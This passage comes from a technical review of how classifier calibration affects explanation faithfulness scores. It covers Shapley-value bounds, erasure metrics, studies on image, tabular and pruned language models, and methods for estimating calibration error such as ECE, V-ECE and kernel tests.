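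The problem is the second term, which doesn't shrink as calibration improves or as the number of features grows. It is about 4.9 at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and still 2.4 at 50%. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so two explanations can differ by at most 2 on any feature and by at most 4 in mean square. The right-hand side exceeds 4 at every confidence level above about 86.5%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. At those levels, any two explanations satisfy the inequality, even exact opposites. Decker and colleagues' earlier workshop paper contains the same inequality.

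The term appears to come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected value. It is exactly what the inequality gives for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4. The inequality becomes useful when one averages many draws, but a local explanation concerns one input.

Decker and colleagues conclude from the theorem that calibrating a model on intact inputs alone is not enough. Their measurements on tabular data and photographs support this conclusion, but the bound doesn't prove it, because an upper limit on the damage can't show that any damage occurs. The limit is also too high to rule damage out.

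For Shapley values, one can get a more useful result by averaging over inputs. It first requires a choice of calibrated model, since there are many. The base-rate classifier is perfectly calibrated too, and all its Shapley values are zero. The natural choice is to replace each output with the actual class frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Pinsker's inequality says that the squared error in any one class's probability is at most half the divergence, so on each subset the average squared error is at most $\text{CE}_{\max}/2$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and the squared error of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors. Averaged over inputs,

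$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\phi_i - \phi_i^*\right)^2\right] \le 2\,\text{CE}_{\max}$$

This is the theorem's first term alone, and it goes to zero with the calibration error. If $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is 0.01, the typical (root mean square) error in an attribution is at most 0.14. For one randomly chosen input, Markov's inequality gives a limit of $2\,\text{CE}_{\max}/\delta$, which is 0.4 at 95% confidence for the same $\text{CE}_{\max}$. When $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is 0.1, that limit is 4, which again excludes nothing.

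$\text{CE}_{\max}$ is hard to check in practice because twenty features have more than a million subsets. Decker and colleagues report the maximum error over erasure levels, and each level pools many random subsets. Errors in opposite directions on different subsets can offset each other when pooled, so the error on the worst single subset may be larger than the reported maximum.

### From the theorems to comprehensiveness and sufficiency

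Theorem 3.2 can't be read as a statement about comprehensiveness, even though both compare outputs with and without certain features. The balanced two-class example shows why. In the next table, the model's accuracy is always 80% and it always returns 0.50 when all features are erased. Only its stated confidence varies. The last column gives the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains all the features.

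| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Predictive power | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.140 | 0.053 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.429 | −0.236 | 0.49 |

Overconfidence lowers predictive power because this score depends on the probability of the true class, which confident mistakes reduce. It can raise comprehensiveness because that score depends on the probability of the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right.

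The theorems also use the same set $S$, fixed in advance, for every input, while a rationale changes from one input to the next. This difference matters in the example of 1,000 two-word reviews. Suppose the praise comes first in half of the mixed reviews, and in half of the positive mixed reviews. The classifier is then calibrated whether the first or the second word is deleted from every review. If it also returns 0.55, the overall share of positive reviews, when both words are deleted, it meets the condition of Corollary 3.3. But it is still miscalibrated when the explanation determines which word is deleted from each review.

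To reach the erasure scores, one has to measure calibration error on the inputs that the explanation itself produces. Let $\text{CE}_{\text{full}}$ be the error on intact inputs and $\text{CE}_{\text{erased}}$ the error after removing each input's own rationale, both against the original labels. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each of the two probabilities in comprehensiveness gives

$$\left|\,\text{average comprehensiveness} - \text{average difference in frequencies}\,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{full}}}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{erased}}}{2}}$$

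For sufficiency, the second error is measured on inputs reduced to their rationales. If the errors are 0.02 and 0.08, average comprehensiveness can differ from the difference in frequencies by at most 0.30. This limit is nearly exact when probabilities are close to an even split. For the model that assigns a probability of 0.58 and is right half the time, the limit and the true gap are both 0.08. The limit is loose when probabilities are near certainty. For the model that assigns 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, the error is 0.429 and the limit is 0.46, but the true gap is 0.19.

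The same reasoning gives a sufficient condition for this correction to leave a ranking unchanged. When we compare two explanation methods on the same model and inputs, the error on the intact inputs cancels. The method with the higher average comprehensiveness stays ahead if its lead is larger than the sum of the two erased-input terms. If each method has an error of 0.02, the lead must exceed 0.20. In DeYoung and colleagues' film review results, LIME led attention weights by only 0.058. To guarantee that order, both methods' calibration errors would have to be below about 0.0017 at every rationale size, but the smallest maximum that Decker and colleagues found before recalibration was 0.012. The order may still be right, but this kind of proof can't confirm it without far better calibration than they measured.

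## Experiments that vary calibration and measure faithfulness

The theorems don't establish how much miscalibration distorts faithfulness scores in practice. An ideal experiment would change only a classifier's confidence, then recompute the scores for the same explanations. Existing studies depart from this design in different ways. *Model Explanations under Calibration* (Jain, 2019) found that attention weights gave unstable explanations of poorly calibrated recommender systems. Decker and colleagues credit two later studies with the first empirical evidence that calibration might improve explanations: Scafarto and colleagues' work on images and Löfström and colleagues' 2023 work on tabular data.

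### Image classifiers before and after calibration

Scafarto and colleagues calibrated five image classifiers and compared their explanations before and after. They used CIFAR-100, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birds (photographs of 200 bird species). They fitted each calibrator on 2,500 or 3,000 images and computed the explanations on 2,500 others.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Dirichlet calibration |
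|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Food-101 | 44.7% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50, Food-101 | 81.7% | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Birds | 79.8% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Dirichlet calibration takes the logarithms of all the class probabilities, multiplies them by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted constant for each class and applies the softmax function. For 200 classes, it fits 40,200 parameters, while temperature scaling fits one. Dirichlet calibration can also change the predicted class.

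The study tested four explanation methods. Sensitivity uses the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and Integrated Gradients averages such gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The other two need only the model's output probabilities. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives each pixel a high score if the predicted class's probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth region whose removal lowers the probability as much as possible. It chooses a mask $m$, with a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) for each pixel, that minimises

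$$\lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(m) + F(x \odot m)_c$$

The first term penalises removing pixels, and the second, the total variation, penalises ragged masks. The third is the probability of the predicted class $c$ on the masked image.

Scafarto and colleagues scored each heat map by its normalised deletion area, removing pixels by blurring them. Meaningful Perturbation had the lowest area before calibration, followed by RISE, and these two methods also improved the most. Scores for the two gradient methods hardly changed. The deletion areas appear only in charts, so the gains are hard to state exactly.

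They also measured the share of images on which a method had a smaller deletion area than a random order of removal. Calibration raised this share for every combination of model and method except one. The comparison is useful because it scores the method and the random order on the same model, but changing the temperature can still reverse which of the two has the smaller deletion area.

Dirichlet calibration had a larger effect than temperature scaling, even though the two usually gave similar ECEs. Scafarto and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class. If so, part of its effect comes from those changes in class, and the temperature scaling results are better evidence about the effect of confidence.

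Scafarto and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, which use the network's internal workings, but left them out of the paper because calibration had little effect on them. Including them would have made explanations look less sensitive to calibration overall.

Scafarto and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use the deletion area. Calibration made the maps from Meaningful Perturbation much smoother, cutting their total variation by a factor of about ten. When they added slight noise to 150 CIFAR-100 images, the method's maps also changed less on the calibrated model, though calibration made no difference to the stability of most other methods. These tests show that calibration changed the explanations themselves, but a smooth or stable map can still be unfaithful. They link smoothness to how easily people can read the map, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

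### Why these two methods respond to calibration

RISE averages probabilities, and probability is a nonlinear function of the lead, so changing the temperature can change how RISE ranks pixels. Suppose one region of an image is visible in two of the masked versions, where a two-class model gives the predicted class leads of 6 and −1. Another region is visible in two other versions, each with a lead of 1. At $T = 1$ the average probabilities are 0.633 and 0.731, so RISE ranks the second region higher. At $T = 3$ they are 0.649 and 0.583, so it ranks the first region higher.

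With Meaningful Perturbation, temperature changes the balance between the probability and the two penalties. On a saturated model, removing the first few important pixels barely lowers the probability but still incurs a penalty. Raising the temperature makes their removal lower the probability more, which has much the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

This suggests another explanation for the improvement. Meaningful Perturbation is known to produce visual artefacts unless its settings are carefully tuned, and Scafarto and colleagues did not fine-tune the optimiser. Calibration may have partly made up for poor settings, as they suggest when they recommend it for cases where tuning isn't feasible. Comparing the models with penalties tuned separately for each would show how much of the gain remains.

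### Changing the explanation and changing the score

Recalibrating a model and rerunning the explanation method can change both the rationale and the probabilities used to score it. Suppose a two-class model starts with a lead of 6, and a temperature of 3 calibrates it. Deleting the rationale computed on the raw model leaves a lead of 2, and deleting the one computed on the calibrated model leaves a lead of 1. The comprehensiveness is then:

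| Rationale computed on | Scored on the raw model | Scored on the calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.117 | 0.220 |
| Calibrated model | 0.266 | 0.298 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the faithfulness score rises from 0.117 to 0.298, but more than half of this rise, 0.103, would occur even if the explanation stayed the same. Testing whether the new rationale is better requires scoring both rationales on the same model. The new rationale scores higher on both models, by 0.150 on the raw one and 0.078 on the calibrated one. If each rationale scored higher only on the model that produced it, the experiment would not show that calibration had improved the explanations.

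Scafarto and colleagues report only a comparison of results before and after calibration. To show that the calibrated probabilities don't distort this comparison, they normalise the curves and note that random removal gives similar results both times.

The random order rules out some distortions. For example, if calibration lowered every normalised curve by the same proportion, the random curves would have fallen too. But random removal and removal by importance can take the model through different levels of confidence, and temperature affects some levels more than others. The next example keeps both orders of removal fixed and changes only the temperature of a two-class model.

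| Order of removal | Lead after each quarter of the image | Normalised area at $T=1$ | Normalised area at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| By importance | 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The area for random removal barely changes, while the area for removal by importance falls by 0.07 even though the ranking is the same. The random curve in this example is extreme because the model's output doesn't change until the last quarter of the image is removed. Curves from real images decline more gradually and so cover more of the range, which makes the check more informative than it is in this example. The check still doesn't prove that the scores are comparable for a good ranking.

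The gradient methods provide a second check, which Scafarto and colleagues don't discuss. Calibration hardly changed the gradient methods' deletion areas, and it changed their maps less than those from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. If the new probabilities alone had produced a large improvement, the gradient methods should have improved too, so it is more likely that part of the gain for the other two methods came from better maps. The check is limited because the gradient methods had larger deletion areas, so their curves fell more slowly than the curves that improved most.

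Scafarto and colleagues applied Meaningful Perturbation to the two CIFAR-100 networks at a range of fixed temperatures. The average deletion area was lowest when the network was calibrated and rose as it became either overconfident or underconfident. They read this as a clear link between calibration and faithfulness.

A fixed ranking can produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier has 100 classes and the predicted class leads each of the other 99 by 10. Each fifth of the image removed lowers all these leads by 2, until they reach 0. The order of removal never changes, but the normalised deletion area does:

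| Temperature | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised deletion area | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, very high and very low confidence both reduce the effect of removing features, so the area is smallest at intermediate confidence. This pattern doesn't depend on calibration, because the example includes no information about which class is correct.

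On both networks, the area was smallest at the calibrated temperature. This match would be unlikely by chance, but both temperatures depend on the scale of the logits. If all of a network's logits were twice as large, the temperature that calibrates it would double, and so would the temperature that gives the smallest area for a fixed ranking. The two temperatures therefore tend to rise and fall together, though they need not be equal. Repeating the test with the maps from a single temperature would separate the effect of changing the maps from the direct effect of temperature on the area. If the area were still smallest at the same temperature, the maps would not be the reason.

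Scafarto and colleagues measured ECE only on intact images, so it is unknown whether the fitted temperatures also calibrated the networks on the blurred images used for the deletion curves. They suspect that the deletion area favours methods that highlight whole regions over methods that pick out fine detail. They considered ROAR, a test that retrains the model after removing the important pixels, but it required too much computation.

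"Calibrate to interpret" is reasonable advice for anyone who uses Meaningful Perturbation or RISE on an overconfident image classifier. Calibration clearly changes the maps, and it makes those from Meaningful Perturbation smoother and more stable. The study gives no evidence that the maps get worse, but the deletion areas don't establish how much more faithful the new maps are.

### LIME on recalibrated tabular models

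Löfström and colleagues tested LIME on 25 public two-class datasets. Their classifiers were random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The developers of calibrated-explanations, a software package that computes explanations from calibrated probabilities, say their method grew out of this study.

They calibrated the classifiers in two ways before running LIME. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the labels. It resembles temperature scaling but can also shift the curve sideways, which may change some predicted classes. Venn-Abers calibration fits a rising step function twice for each new case, once with the case labelled negative and once with it labelled positive. This gives two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which the formula $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$ combines into one. If $p_0$ is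 0.70 and $p_1$ is 0.76, the result is 0.717.

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small model, a weighted sum of the features, which also estimates the probability. The calibration error of these estimates can be measured as it is for the classifier, by comparing them with the labels over many cases. Löfström and colleagues found that better calibrated classifiers had better calibrated explanations. After calibration, the explanations' ECE and log loss were also closer to the classifier's.

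This finding concerns whether the explanation matches actual outcomes, which a faithful explanation may not do. Suppose a classifier gives a group of cases a probability of 0.95 and is right on 80% of them. If LIME's sum is also 0.95, it reproduces the classifier's output exactly but has a calibration error of 0.15. After calibration, both numbers are 0.80 and the error disappears, but LIME reproduces the output no better than before. If LIME's sum had been 0.80 for the uncalibrated classifier, it would have been perfectly calibrated but would have differed from the classifier's output by 0.15.

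The closer agreement between the two ECEs is more directly relevant to faithfulness, since we would expect it if LIME followed the calibrated classifiers more closely. But it isn't sufficient evidence, because a classifier and its explanation can have the same ECE and still disagree on individual cases. Even if their probabilities matched exactly, the weights might not divide the probability correctly among the features.

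The study therefore supports calibrating a classifier when people read its LIME weights as changes in the probability of an outcome. It doesn't show that comprehensiveness or sufficiency improves after calibration.

### Language models with attention layers removed

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and ECE on the same language models. They studied pruning, which removes parts of a model to reduce the computation it needs. They removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. They started with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, since these seemed to contribute least.

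They pruned Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of Qwen-3, and tested every version on eight datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and inference. For each version, they computed new explanations with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They averaged both erasure scores over rationales containing 10% to 50% of the text, using 200 examples per dataset and three random seeds.

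Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, and that it could worsen calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The conclusion about faithfulness rests mainly on comprehensiveness, which usually fell. Sufficiency often fell too, which counts as an improvement. They interpret these results to mean that pruned models rely less on the marked words, but that those words are still sufficient for the prediction.

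The next table compares the full model with a pruned one in five cases, all using LIME. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain film reviews, and TweetEval contains tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative.

| Model, dataset and layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SST-2, 1 | 0.689 to 0.790 | 0.110 to 0.049 | 0.126 to 0.029 | 0.105 to 0.213 |
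| Llama-2, Rotten Tomatoes, 1 | 0.623 to 0.780 | 0.092 to 0.046 | 0.128 to 0.038 | 0.080 to 0.192 |
| Mistral, TweetEval, 13 | 0.457 to 0.586 | 0.214 to 0.054 | 0.464 to −0.047 | 0.195 to 0.009 |
| Llama-3, SST-2, 13 | 0.776 to 0.507 | 0.105 to 0.343 | 0.097 to 0.234 | 0.158 to 0.280 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ, 1 | 0.821 to 0.820 | 0.384 to 0.088 | 0.127 to 0.349 | 0.060 to 0.059 |

Removing one layer from Mistral made it more accurate on SST-2, but both erasure scores fell by more than half and the ECE doubled. Llama-2 changed in much the same way on Rotten Tomatoes. On TweetEval, both of Mistral's scores also fell, but its ECE dropped almost to zero. On SST-2, both of Llama-3's scores rose, and so did its ECE. A change in confidence can therefore make both scores rise or fall together, and this can happen whether calibration improves or worsens.

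Llama-3's results on BoolQ are the clearest evidence that calibration may not explain every change in the scores. Removing one layer left its accuracy and ECE almost the same, but LIME's comprehensiveness score fell by about three quarters and its sufficiency score nearly tripled. Kernel SHAP showed the same pattern less strongly. With three layers removed, both LIME scores were close to their original values again. ECE on intact inputs can't explain these changes, although calibration on the shortened inputs may have changed.

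### Did lower confidence cause the fall?

Tropeano and colleagues suggest that a decrease in average confidence may partly explain the lower scores. Their tables don't include average confidence, but one can estimate it from the accuracy and ECE they report. Average confidence equals accuracy minus ECE if a classifier is underconfident in every bin, and accuracy plus ECE if it is overconfident in every bin.

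For the full Mistral model on SST-2, subtracting ECE from accuracy or adding it gives an average confidence of either 0.58 or 0.79. With one layer removed, the two values are 0.58 and 1.003, and the second is impossible because confidence cannot exceed 1. Accuracy minus ECE stays between 0.57 and 0.59 for the full model and every version with up to nine layers removed, which would be a strange coincidence unless the model was underconfident throughout. With ten layers removed, the subtraction gives 0.40. The more probable of two classes must have a probability of at least 0.5, so that version must have been mostly overconfident.

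| Layers removed from Mistral | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.689 | 0.105 | 0.58 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.213 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 0.769 | 0.178 | 0.59 | 0.033 | −0.004 |
| 10 | 0.570 | 0.174 | 0.74 | 0.275 | 0.254 |
| 13 | 0.789 | 0.199 | 0.59 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

Tropeano and colleagues' suggestion fits the change between nine and ten layers, where average confidence and both scores rose sharply, and the change between ten and thirteen, where all three fell. It doesn't fit the removal of the first layer, where the erasure scores fell although average confidence stayed at about 0.58. The ECE doubled there because the model became more accurate without becoming more confident.

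These estimates are rough. If a version was underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, its true average confidence lies between the two values. Tropeano and colleagues also computed the erasure scores on only 200 examples, and the average confidence on those examples may have been different.

Llama-2 on SST-2 is a second case. Its accuracy was 0.491 at fifteen of the sixteen pruning levels, which is what it would get by giving every review the same label. If it was overconfident, its estimated average confidence was 0.80 with one layer removed and 0.79 with twelve removed. Between those two versions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.200 to −0.012 and sufficiency fell from 0.097 to −0.110. Their labels and average confidence were nearly the same, so the difference in scores must come from how their outputs changed when words were missing or from which words LIME marked.

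The choice of words probably explains only part of it. In most of the models and datasets, the full model and its lightly pruned versions shared many of their most important words, and the overlap shrank as more layers were pruned. Agreement with the words that four annotators marked also stayed fairly stable. But that comparison covers only 23 different examples per dataset, and the annotators often disagreed, so it is a weak test of whether the rationales changed.

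The study can't isolate calibration as a cause, because removing a layer changes the model's logits, predictions, explanations and response to missing words all at once. Applying temperature scaling to each version before scoring its explanations would have removed some of the differences in confidence, though not necessarily those on shortened inputs.

None of these studies recalibrated a text classifier and rescored the same rationales. Decker and colleagues recalibrated models under erasure, but only for images and tables. Adding the text experiment to a study like that of Tropeano and colleagues would take little extra computation. Scoring one explanation at five rationale sizes takes eleven inputs: the full text, five versions without the rationale and five with only the rationale. For 200 examples, that makes 2,200 sets of logits. If these are saved, an analyst can compute both scores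 at any temperature without running the model again.

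## Ways to check calibration before reading the scores

The logits saved from an erasure test are also enough to check calibration, as long as the inputs have labels. It is hard to find how often a class is correct among inputs that receive a given probability, because each input has only one label. Evaluators have to estimate this frequency from other inputs with similar probabilities. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics for classifiers and object detectors, with about ten new ones a year since Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, but evaluating explanations requires only a few of them.

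### Reliability diagrams and binned errors

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie close to the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, below it if the classifier is overconfident, and above it if the classifier is underconfident. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows both the direction of the error and the confidence levels at which it occurs.

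Each erasure level (the share of words removed) needs its own reliability diagram, because errors at different levels can cancel when pooled. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.80 to 100 reviews with a tenth of their words removed and is right on 90 of them. It gives the same confidence to 100 reviews with half their words removed and is right on 70. A single diagram of both sets would show 80% accuracy at 0.80, exactly on the diagonal, although the classifier is off by 10 percentage points at each level.

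ECE adds up the gaps in the diagram, so it depends on the bins. Take ten invented predictions:

| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Two bins of equal width, split at a confidence of 0.75, put two predictions in the lower bin and eight in the upper. The lower bin has an accuracy of 1 and an average confidence of 0.65, and the upper bin has an accuracy of 0.625 and an average confidence of 0.90. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.29. If the two bins instead hold five predictions each, their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.60, their average confidences are 0.76 and 0.94, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.19. The ECE is 0.15 with a single bin and 0.39 with one bin per prediction.

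With unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. With little data, chance usually raises it. If a bin holds $n_b$ predictions at confidence $p$ from a perfectly calibrated classifier, the average gap between its accuracy and $p$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_b}}$$

A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on samples of 200 predictions with confidences near 0.80, split into ten bins of 20.

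Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They modelled the confidences on those of real image classifiers. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, and it was smaller with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. Most of the confidences were high, so the lower equal-width bins held few predictions and their accuracies were mostly noise. However, equal-count bins cause numerical problems if most outputs are very close to 0 or 1, because the edges of the bins nearly coincide (*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, 2025).

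Two corrections reduced the bias further. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin, so its result can fall slightly below zero. The sweep estimator increases the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Roelofs and colleagues found the debiased estimator better for perfectly calibrated classifiers and the sweep estimator better for realistic, miscalibrated ones.

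They also asked how many labelled inputs it takes to detect miscalibration reliably while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 inputs, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These numbers come from one family of simulated classifiers, but they give a rough idea of the sample sizes needed. Tropeano and colleagues used 10-bin ECE on datasets of 277 to 3,270 examples, so changes of one or two points in their ECEs may well be noise.

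No fixed number of bins suits every case, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes. For a closely related test of calibration, *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly $n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{2M}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ the size of the error and $M$ the number of bins. Detecting an error one fifth as large therefore takes 25 times as many inputs, which roughly agrees with the simulated figures of 500 and 10,000. Using four times as many bins halves the ratio. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias in a squared version of ECE disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so if 10 bins suit 1,000 inputs,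 8,000 inputs would get 20. A simple safeguard is to report several versions of ECE side by side, as *h-calibration* (2025) does with equal-width, equal-count, debiased and sweep estimates.

ECE can also be very small when a few predictions are severely overconfident. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.999999 and gets one wrong, its ECE is only 0.001, although a calibrated classifier would make one such mistake in a million predictions. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes the calibrated size ratio to detect this kind of overconfidence. The ratio is the sum of $1/(1-\text{confidence})$ over the wrong predictions, divided by the total number of predictions. It is near 1 for a calibrated classifier and 1,000 for the classifier in this example. The ratio is useful before an erasure test because inputs with such high confidence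 are also saturated, so deletions hardly change the probability.

### Errors for every class

Erasure scores need class-wise calibration, which standard ECE doesn't measure. Class-wise ECE bins the probabilities of each class $k$ separately and averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{n_{bk}}{n}\left|\bar{y}_{bk}-\bar{c}_{bk}\right|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of inputs in bin $b$ for class $k$, $\bar{c}_{bk}$ is their average predicted probability for that class, and $\bar{y}_{bk}$ is the share of them that belong to it.

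With many classes, class-wise ECE is mostly an average of tiny errors on tiny probabilities. Suppose a classifier with 100 equally common classes always gives its top class 0.90, spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly, and is right 60% of the time. Its top-class ECE is 0.30, but its class-wise ECE is 0.006. A thresholded version counts only probabilities above a cut-off such as 0.01, which gives an average gap of 0.30 here. Lane reports a recommendation to use thresholding when there are more than 100 classes.

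### Smoothed and cross-validated estimates

Kernel methods replace the bins with a weighted average in which predictions with similar confidence count most. A small change in one confidence then changes the estimate only slightly, whereas with bins it may move the prediction into the next bin. The analyst must choose a bandwidth, which sets how far the average reaches. A bandwidth that is too wide smooths away real calibration errors, and one that is too narrow leaves noise in the estimate.

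SmoothECE, a kernel method from 2024, removes this choice. It smooths the differences between labels and confidences, and sets the bandwidth equal to the resulting calibration error. Berta, Braun and colleagues point out in *V-ECE* (2026) that this result shouldn't be read as a limit on the unsmoothed error, because it is a smoothed quantity. In 2022, Popordanoska and colleagues published a kernel estimator for several classes that compares whole lists of class probabilities. In 2024 they extended it to errors based on proper losses, a family that includes the divergence Decker and colleagues report. Both versions still require a bandwidth.

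Smoothing doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In Roelofs and colleagues' realistic simulations, an older kernel estimator was much more biased than the binned ones. In Berta and colleagues' tests on problems with 3 to 26 classes, Popordanoska and colleagues' 2022 estimator overestimated the true error 99% of the time.

Berta and colleagues' own method, V-ECE, uses cross-validation to avoid overestimating the calibration error. For two classes, it splits the labelled inputs into five parts and fits a recalibration function on four of them. The function then estimates whether each predicted probability in the fifth part is too high or too low. If it is too high, V-ECE records the probability minus the label (1 or 0), and if it is too low, the label minus the probability. The average of these numbers estimates the calibration error. For predictions at 0.90 that are right 80% of the time, a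 function that correctly classes them as too high gives 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.10, which is the true gap. A function that classes them as too low gives −0.10. Mistakes by the function can therefore only lower the estimate on average, so V-ECE tends to give a lower limit. Averaging the two directions separately also shows how much of the error is overconfidence.

Berta and colleagues tested the estimators on tabular classifiers with simulated labels, so they knew the true error. For two classes, most estimators that used the same inputs for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The default V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true two-class error. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate, so using it for two classes loses little accuracy. With more classes, V-ECE was clearly the best of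 the five estimators tested. Many of the two-class classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median error of 0.012, and none of the inputs were erased, so the results may differ for a badly miscalibrated classifier.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. For two classes, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of one class and the label, and the log loss is the cross-entropy used to fit a temperature. Both improve when a classifier is better calibrated, but also when it separates the classes better. The Brier score splits exactly into

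$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

where reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far the observed frequencies spread from the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the data. Lane points out that the split is of little use if every prediction has a different probability, because each group then contains one input.

The next table shows both scores for three of the invented classifiers from the comparison with the base-rate classifier. Half the reviews come from a group that is 90% positive and half from a group that is 30% positive.

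| Classifier | Probability of "positive" in each group | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Informative | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.191 | 0.771 |

The overconfident classifier has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated base-rate classifier but a worse log loss, so neither score alone shows which classifier is calibrated. Both scores also rise when someone deletes informative words from the input, even if calibration stays perfect, so a rising loss along a deletion curve isn't evidence of miscalibration. In addition, a single label with a probability near zero can dominate the average log loss.

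The drop in log loss from recalibration is more informative than the log loss itself. Berta and colleagues showed earlier that the calibration error equals the loss that the best recalibration would remove. If temperature scaling fitted on one half of the erased inputs lowers the log loss on the other half by 0.05, the calibration error, measured as a divergence, is probably at least about 0.05.

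### Tests of calibration

A hypothesis test can be used to check whether the measured ECE is larger than chance would produce in a calibrated classifier. One way to run the test is to repeatedly draw new labels at random from the classifier's own probabilities, which makes it calibrated by construction, and compute the ECE each time. For the ten invented predictions with two equal-count bins, the average simulated ECE is 0.12. It is at least as large as the observed 0.19 in 17% of simulations, which is too often to conclude that the classifier is miscalibrated, even though it is wrong on two of its five most confident predictions.

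Vaicenavicius and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on calibration lacked a principled approach to such tests, and used a related resampling technique. Widmann and colleagues proposed kernel tests in the same year. Let $y_i$ be the label of input $i$ (1 or 0) and $c_i$ its probability. For two classes, one of their statistics is the average over all pairs of

$$(y_i-c_i)\,k(c_i,c_j)\,(y_j-c_j)$$

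where the kernel $k$ is large when the two probabilities are close. If a classifier is too confident around 0.90, predictions near 0.90 tend to miss in the same direction, so their products are positive on average. For a calibrated classifier, the products average zero. The full version uses the whole list of class probabilities. In a comparison that Lane describes, on synthetic datasets of 250 inputs, tests that resampled ECE were unreliable and became worse with more classes. The kernel statistic that averages over all pairs worked well with up to 1,000 classes, but its test can take a lot of computation.

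Passing a calibration test is weak evidence of calibration if the sample is small. If the sample is large enough, every real classifier fails, because none is perfectly calibrated. An estimate of the calibration error with an interval is more useful than a pass or fail, because an analyst interpreting a drop of 0.30 needs to know whether the error is 0.01 or 0.15.

Tests of local calibration check whether errors cancel between groups. A classifier is locally calibrated on some features $V$ if, for every value $v$ of those features and every probability $p$,

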